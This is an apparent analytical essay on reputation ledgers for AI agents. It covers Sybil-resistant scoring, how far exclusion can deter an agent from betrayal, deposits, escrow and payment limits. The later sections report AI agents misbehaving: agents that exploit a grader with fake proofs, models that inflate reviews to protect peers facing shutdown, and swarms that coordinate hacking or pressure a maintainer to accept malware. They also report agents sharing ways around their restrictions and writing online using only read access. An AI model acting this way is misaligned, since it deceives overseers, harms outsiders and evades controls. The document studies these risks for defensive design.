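Ramji and colleagues worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most x402 payments. Their system, Anduin, needs no public starting set. When C considers a new provider, Anduin looks for customers that the new provider shares with providers C already pays.

Suppose C has paid $4 to a provider P. One other customer has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider N, while another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways of scoring N:

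- **Shared limit:** all customers together can contribute no more than the $4 that C spent at P, so N scores 4.
- **Separate limits:** each customer can contribute up to $4, so N scores 4 + 1 = 5.
- **Pooled limits:** the two customers share a combined limit of $8, so N scores 8.

An attacker can create fake customers for N, but they count only if they also spend money at P, which the attacker doesn't control. Ramji and colleagues prove that N's score can't exceed what the fake customers spent at providers like P, however many fake customers there are.

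The test of Anduin used x402 payments from March to August 2026 and 813 buyers that later tried a new provider. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose. It also gives the estimated cost of raising an attacker's provider to first place, or into the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Scoring method | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
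|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, shared limit | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate limits | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled limits | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

With pooled limits, Anduin predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers does, but first place costs 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. An attacker who targeted only the biggest buyer could reach the top of its list for $291, about 2% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. The test measured which provider buyers chose next, not whether the provider did good work.

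These costs may overstate what a large company would lose. Ramji and colleagues treat all spending at honest providers as lost, but the attacker receives services in return. If the company needed those services anyway, it could buy them through its fake customers, and the attack would cost it little more than the extra fees.

A patient attacker is a more serious threat, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers C already uses. Suppose the attacker first uses one provider to sell C something useful for $5. Its fake customers can then "buy" from both that provider and N, and the money returns to the attacker each time. With separate or pooled limits, each fake customer adds up to $5 to N's score for two fees totaling about 3.4 cents. The shared limit would cap the total at $5, but the version with that limit rarely ranked the right provider first.

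Honest newcomers face a slow start. A new provider has no score until it wins a customer that also uses one of C's providers, and a new buyer sees no scores at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers, which somebody again has to choose.

A ledger of unpaid favours could adapt Anduin's approach by having C count only help that it can trace to agents that have helped C. An attacker would then have to do some real work first, as K did. To stop K's three identities from each using the same 10 units of credit, C could deduct whatever it gave them from K's own credit. K's identities could then take no more in total than K had given. However, an honest newcomer would get help only if an established agent risked its own credit.

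## Which defectors does losing a good reputation fail to deter?

Even if every entry in the ledger is true, the worst that participants can do to a defector is stop helping it. That threat gives an agent no reason to be honest if it would gain more from one betrayal than from all the help it could expect in the future.

### How large a betrayal can exclusion deter?

Suppose participants permanently exclude any agent that betrays one of them, and never help an agent whose record they can't see. A is in good standing and could betray a participant for a one-off gain of G. What A would lose works out as follows:

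1. In good standing, A receives p × q × b per round on average, where p is again the share of participants and q the chance that one sees its record.
2. A participant asks A for help in a fraction p of rounds, so keeping its good standing costs A p × c per round.
3. Good standing is therefore worth p × (q × b − c) per round. After exclusion, A receives nothing and stops helping.
4. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, so all the rounds from the next one onwards are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as a single round.

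Exclusion deters the betrayal only if

G ≤ δ × p × (q × b − c) / (1 − δ).

With b = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, good standing is worth 1.8 per round and the ceiling is 16.2. If an ordinary favour takes a dollar's worth of computing time, A would lose by stealing $10 but gain by stealing $20. The table shows how the ceiling changes when only one of these numbers changes.

| Change to the example | Largest gain that exclusion deters |
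|---|---|
| None | 16.2 |
| Help is worth 2 instead of 5 | 3.2 |
| 30% of agents participate | 8.1 |
| Participants see every record | 21.6 |
| The next round counts half as much (δ = 0.5) | 1.8 |
| The next round counts almost in full (δ = 0.99) | 178.2 |

Whether exclusion deters an agent depends most on the agent's patience. If δ is very close to 1, as it may be for fast agents that expect to keep running, exclusion can deter quite large thefts.

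Milder penalties deter much less. If participants refused A for only one round, A would lose 2.16. But long penalties also punish honest agents whose recipients forget to sign, so a ledger should probably reserve permanent exclusion for serious betrayals that the victim can prove. The ceiling also falls if A can return under a new name. It is at most 5.4 if participants help half of the strangers that ask.

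The formula contains A's gain but not the victim's loss. Exclusion can therefore deter A from skipping a security check to save a dollar, even if the victim would lose a million, as long as the victim can trace the damage to A.

### Building a record to spend it

Agent L plans from the start to betray someone. While it builds its record, it earns 1.8 per round like any honest participant, so it loses little by preparing except the help it misses as a newcomer.

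Suppose participants trust an agent with 2 more for each acknowledgement it has earned. After eight acknowledgements L could steal 16, which is just below the ceiling. After nine it could steal 18, and betrayal becomes worthwhile because the favours L can expect in the future are worth no more than before.

*Tempting the Agent* models this problem. The model separates how good an agent's reputation is from how much evidence supports it, and assumes that an agent gets more business as either increases. At any point the agent can keep working honestly, or steal a fraction of the value that others have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Because a better reputation brings more business, it increases both what the agent would lose by stealing and how much it could steal.

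Which effect is larger depends on how much the agent earns from honest work. Suppose L handles the same sum of money every round and keeps a fixed percentage as its fee. With δ = 0.9, its future fees are worth nine times the fee for one round. If L could run off with the whole sum, it would earn more by staying honest only if its fee were at least 11%. This threshold is the same for any sum, provided L expects to keep handling sums of that size. A single job much larger than L's usual work adds more to the temptation than to L's future income.

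Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, warn that an agent could build a good record within hours through many small exchanges, then exploit it in a valuable one. A human fraudster might need months, and would find it harder to behave perfectly throughout or to run thousands of copies of the scheme.

A ledger could slow this down by recording the value of each task. C could then ignore a hundred tiny favours when deciding whether to trust L with a large sum, so L would have to handle large sums honestly first. This would deter some agents, but a patient one would still betray later.

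### Agents that will soon shut down

An agent that knows when it will shut down has less to lose as the date approaches. In the example, the largest gain that exclusion deters falls to 6.6 with five rounds left, 1.6 with one round left, and zero in the last round.

Participants that know the shutdown date can protect themselves by not trusting the agent with anything valuable near the end. They can still do it small favours, since their reward for doing so comes from their own records. An operator could also withhold the date from the agent. An agent that sees a 10% chance of shutdown each round has a δ of 0.9 until the end, although a capable agent might guess the date from other clues.

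The operator could instead pass the agent's record to its successor. This gives the operator a reason to want good conduct until the last round, but the outgoing agent may not care what record its successor inherits.

The threat of shutdown might also make the ledger less accurate. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which models inflated their reviews of other agents that faced shutdown. If operators shut down agents that participants have excluded, recipients might conceal a betrayal to protect the agent responsible.

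### When the gain comes from somewhere else

Exclusion matters to an agent only if it needs other agents' help to reach its goal. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, describes a 2026 Google DeepMind study in which agents did not need that help. The researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. All the agents ran on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and could exchange messages, post on a public board and read each other's accepted solutions. An automatic grader decided which solutions to accept.

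After the agents had solved about half of the problems, one of them found a way to make the grader accept fake proofs. Others learned the method from the shared library and from messages, and within half an hour the agents had "solved" every remaining problem. By Clark's account, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw readily, 5% hesitated and then joined in, 24% refused and protested, and the other 62% never found out about it.

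The protesters warned their peers, reported the flaw to the organizers and proposed repairs. One announced a boycott. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it or punish whoever submitted it.

A reputation ledger would probably not have helped much. Credit came from the grader, so a cheating agent no longer needed anything from its peers, and the value of their help, b in the formula above, had fallen to almost nothing. Most agents didn't know about the cheating, so they couldn't have refused to help the cheaters, and the problems ran out before a later penalty could have any effect. A power to cancel the credit might have worked.

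The agents that hesitated also had reasons to cheat that a ledger could strengthen. A solved problem disappeared from the pool, so honest agents lost their work whenever a cheater got there first. The agents had been warned that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it, but some saw false proofs pass and concluded that the threat was a bluff. A ledger could have the same effect if known defectors kept their good standing. This was one case study with copies of a single model, so the percentages may be very different in other populations.

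### Helping each other to harm outsiders

An attacker that breaks into a company's computers doesn't need favours from that company, and the company may not belong to the ledger. If the attacker doesn't need help from the ledger's participants either, the threat of losing its good reputation won't deter it. If it does need their help, it may still be able to keep its good reputation after attacking a company outside the ledger, because the ledger only records how it treats other participants.

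Participants may even help attack outsiders. Suppose B asks A to help it break into an outsider's database. Helping lowers A's payoff by 1, raises B's by 5, and lowers the outsider's by 20. A and B together gain 4, but all three together lose 16. A's reputation still improves, because B signs an acknowledgement of the help and the outsider has no entry to sign that would record its loss.

Refusing could damage A's reputation, because B is in good standing. The assessment rule must therefore excuse an agent that refuses a harmful request. But A could then call any request harmful when it wants to save 1, so someone would have to judge whether B's request was harmful.

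Recent incidents show that agents will cooperate in this way without a ledger. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Clark reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They used it to help one another by pooling their answers to a task and sharing ways around their restrictions.

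Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe when it acts alone. A ledger that makes cooperation easier could therefore also help agents cooperate to cause harm. Its designers could let outsiders file complaints, but complaints from people with no identity in the ledger are as easy to forge as acknowledgements. Participants that profit from the harm would also have little reason to adopt a rule that punishes it.

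### Can a reputation belong to a language-model agent?

So far, A has been a single agent that loses something when its record turns bad. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents aren't like this, and that reputation is therefore the wrong tool for governing them. In their account, reputation works only if the agent persists, meets others repeatedly, remembers what happened, behaves as its past would predict, and loses something from a bad reputation. Others must also be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment, and a new identity must be hard to obtain.

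They give four reasons why language-model agents fail to meet these conditions:

- An agent is an assembly of parts. Its operator can replace the model, the instructions, the tools or the memory without changing the agent's name.
- A different prompt can make the same model behave very differently, and models also drift from their assigned character in ordinary conversations.
- The model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it doesn't learn from a penalty. Any memory it has is outside the model, where others can erase or alter it. One attack planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2%.
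- Anyone who runs an agent can copy it, delete it or start a fresh one within seconds.

A ledger keeps its entries under an agent's name even when the components that determine the agent's behavior change. Suppose A earns 50 acknowledgements and its operator then switches it to a cheaper model. C still sees the 50 acknowledgements, although the agent that earned them no longer exists. The old model also had no incentive to protect a record that its replacement would use. Hu and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 allows this kind of switch because it ties an agent's identity to a wallet.

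Hu and colleagues compare the problem to judging people with dissociative identity disorder, in whom several personalities with separate memories may share one body. Courts have never settled which personality should answer for a crime. The researchers think agents are a harder case because agents don't even share a body.

The argument is strongest against using a record to predict behavior. After A's model changes, its old acknowledgements may be of very little use in predicting what it will do next. Dating the entries doesn't solve this, since the model could have changed an hour ago.

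This objection is weaker against using a record as an incentive. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in a "virtual jail". The agent may write that it is sorry, but it forgets the lesson when its context resets. Its record, however, stays in the ledger. An agent that loses its memory every night can look up its record every morning and work out how another betrayal would affect its chances of getting help. Exclusion can deter even an agent that doesn't suffer from it, as long as the agent has a goal that is harder to reach without others.

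Language models cooperated much more in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* and RepuNet when reputations were at stake. Hu and colleagues argue, fairly, that RepuNet worked because its agents had lasting identities and stable configurations, and nobody attacked the system. A better test would replace some agents' models partway through without telling the others, then measure how much cooperation remained.

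Hu and colleagues also overstate a premise when they write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when new names are free. Friedman and Resnick's model still allows almost full cooperation if newcomers accept worse treatment at first and players stay for many rounds.

### Attaching the record to the owner

One reply is that the record should belong to the person or company responsible for the agent. A company still exists after it changes models, and it remembers its penalties. It also loses money when others refuse to deal with it, so it has a reason to choose a model that behaves well.

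This also raises the ceiling on deterrence. If a company runs a thousand agents like A, and participants exclude them all when one steals, the company stands to lose 16,200 instead of 16.2. But if each agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 rounds, the company can expect its first exclusion after about ten rounds. Participants would need to penalize mistakes less than betrayals, but the two are often hard to tell apart.

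Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works when there is a clear operator. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. In extreme cases nobody is responsible, such as when an agent creates another agent or keeps running after its owner has abandoned it. Participants can refuse to help ownerless agents, much as they do with unlisted ones. This avoids giving them favours, but it doesn't stop them from attacking participants.

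Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also doubt that holding humans responsible is enough. They consider it essential to tie each action to a human, which they call "thin" identity. But agents already make many decisions that no human reviews, and their goals can differ from their owners'. The law will therefore need to give agents incentives directly, which requires "thick" identity, meaning a way to pick out lasting units with coherent goals.

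Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action would need a digital certificate, so others could trace it to the A-corp and its human owners. The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its AIs need. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any other AI might waste those resources or break the law and leave the A-corp to pay damages. A-corps that share control with the wrong AIs would run out of money, and the remaining A-corps would each behave like a single agent.

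An A-corp would suit a reputation ledger well because it could keep one record while its models changed. But the prediction about how A-corps would organize themselves is theoretical, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough. A ledger that depended on A-corps would therefore need legislation first.

In the meantime, the ledger could record both the owner and the configuration. Hu and colleagues suggest cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and giving the agent a new evaluation and a fresh reputation whenever any of these changes. In the example, an agent that starts again with no standing misses help worth about 4 before it earns its first acknowledgement. If its operator upgrades it every 100 rounds, this loss is small compared with the 180 that good standing is worth over that time. But an agent's memory can change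 after every exchange. If every change reset its reputation, it could never build one, so someone must decide which changes should trigger a reset.

### Deposits and escrow

A deposit adds a penalty that doesn't depend on future help. Suppose A could steal 100 from a client. A would lose 16.2 by being excluded, so a deposit of 83.8 makes up the difference. If victims can prove only half of such thefts, both penalties apply only half the time, and the deposit must be 183.8. Contracts, which raised cooperation more than reputation did in CoopEval, also rely on someone who can collect a penalty.

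Deposits deter agents that will soon shut down, as long as their owners care about the money, but they also burden honest agents. If tying up money costs A 1% of the deposit per round, a deposit of 83.8 uses up almost half of the 1.8 that A gains from its good standing. *Tempting the Agent* similarly finds that a larger stake makes misconduct less attractive but honest work more expensive, and can change how much effort the agent makes. Hu and colleagues add that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, but that the deterrent would then be the deposit instead of reputation.

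Escrow removes part of the temptation to defect. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, a client puts the payment for a task in escrow, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or return it. The provider can't take the payment and disappear, but it could still misuse data the client gave it for the task, and the evaluator could be careless or biased. The inflated reviews that Fortune reports are a reason not to choose an evaluator that cares about the provider's survival.

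Neither method suits small favours. If A has to put down a deposit and pay an evaluator before it translates a document, the arrangements may cost more than the translation.

### Limiting how much is at risk

Participants can also avoid tempting an agent by never trusting it with more than it would lose if excluded. In the example, C would trust A with at most 16.2. But if three participants each trust A with 10 at the same time, A can take 30 and lose only 16.2. The limit must therefore apply to the total A is handling for all participants.

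*AgentValve* takes a related approach in which each agent sets limits for the agents it trusts. The system allows a payment only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and has room for the full amount. It then reserves that amount along the chain so that no other payment can use it. The system releases the reservation if the buyer is satisfied, but permanently removes the amount from the limits if the buyer complains.

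Suppose two honest agents each extend a limit of 10 to members of a criminal group. Honest agents can then have no more than 20 at risk with the group at any one time, no matter how many identities the group creates or how much its members claim to trust each other. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its original limit. It grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler systems, one that added up all positive feedback and one that added up all reported sales.

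But the system also blocks many honest payments. In a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of the requested payments were impossible because the chains didn't have enough capacity. Even the loosest of three representative settings allowed only half of all requests. In larger and denser artificial networks, the system could allow nearly all requests. Approving a typical payment to a familiar seller also costs 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for a favour worth a few cents.

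Patient attackers remain a problem. When a buyer is satisfied with a $10 purchase, its limit for that seller rises by $10. After ten such sales, L could take an extra $100 from the same buyer in one payment. The limit forces L to do honest work first, but it isn't based on how much L would lose by being excluded. *AgentValve* also acknowledges that the system limits the losses possible at one moment, not the total over time. If buyers don't notice bad work before a deadline, the system releases the reservation and the seller can cheat again.

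Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by paying honest sellers and then complaining. If the system allows chains of up to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most nine dollars' worth of limits.

### Verification, liability and access controls

Some betrayals begin with a false claim that the victim couldn't check. ARIA, a British research agency, has given £2.4 million to CCTI, a centre developing cryptographic proofs for agents with no shared history. In one example, a supplier's agent claims that its company is financially stable and has a small carbon footprint, but the records are confidential. A proof could confirm the claim without revealing the records. CCTI hypothesises that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise wouldn't. Even if it is right, a proof about a company's finances can't show that its agent will keep a promise.

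Legal liability covers cases that the ledger can't. Someone outside the ledger can sue, and an owner can still owe damages after its agent has shut down. The penalty also depends on the victim's loss, which isn't a factor in the ledger. But someone first has to trace the agent to its owner. Chan and colleagues suggest that a link between the two could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on its owner's behalf. Courts are too slow and expensive for disputes over small favours, and an owner with no money has little to fear from them.

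Access controls can work even if neither the agent nor its owner cares about a penalty. Chan and colleagues describe channels that agents would use to reach a website or other service, separate from the one humans use. If harmful software began to spread among agents, the service could close their channel and leave the human one open. They also describe oversight layers, which flag an agent's risky actions so that a person or a trusted program can reject them. A company can benefit from an oversight layer even if few others have one, whereas a reputation ledger needs many participants.

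Hu and colleagues go further and propose replacing reputation with constant monitoring and automatic intervention. They admit that this could limit useful autonomy, that agents may learn to evade the monitoring, and that nobody has yet studied how the parts would work together.

Controls also fail when an agent finds an unexpected use for its access. The agents on the German wiki were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, and they found a way to write using only their permission to read.
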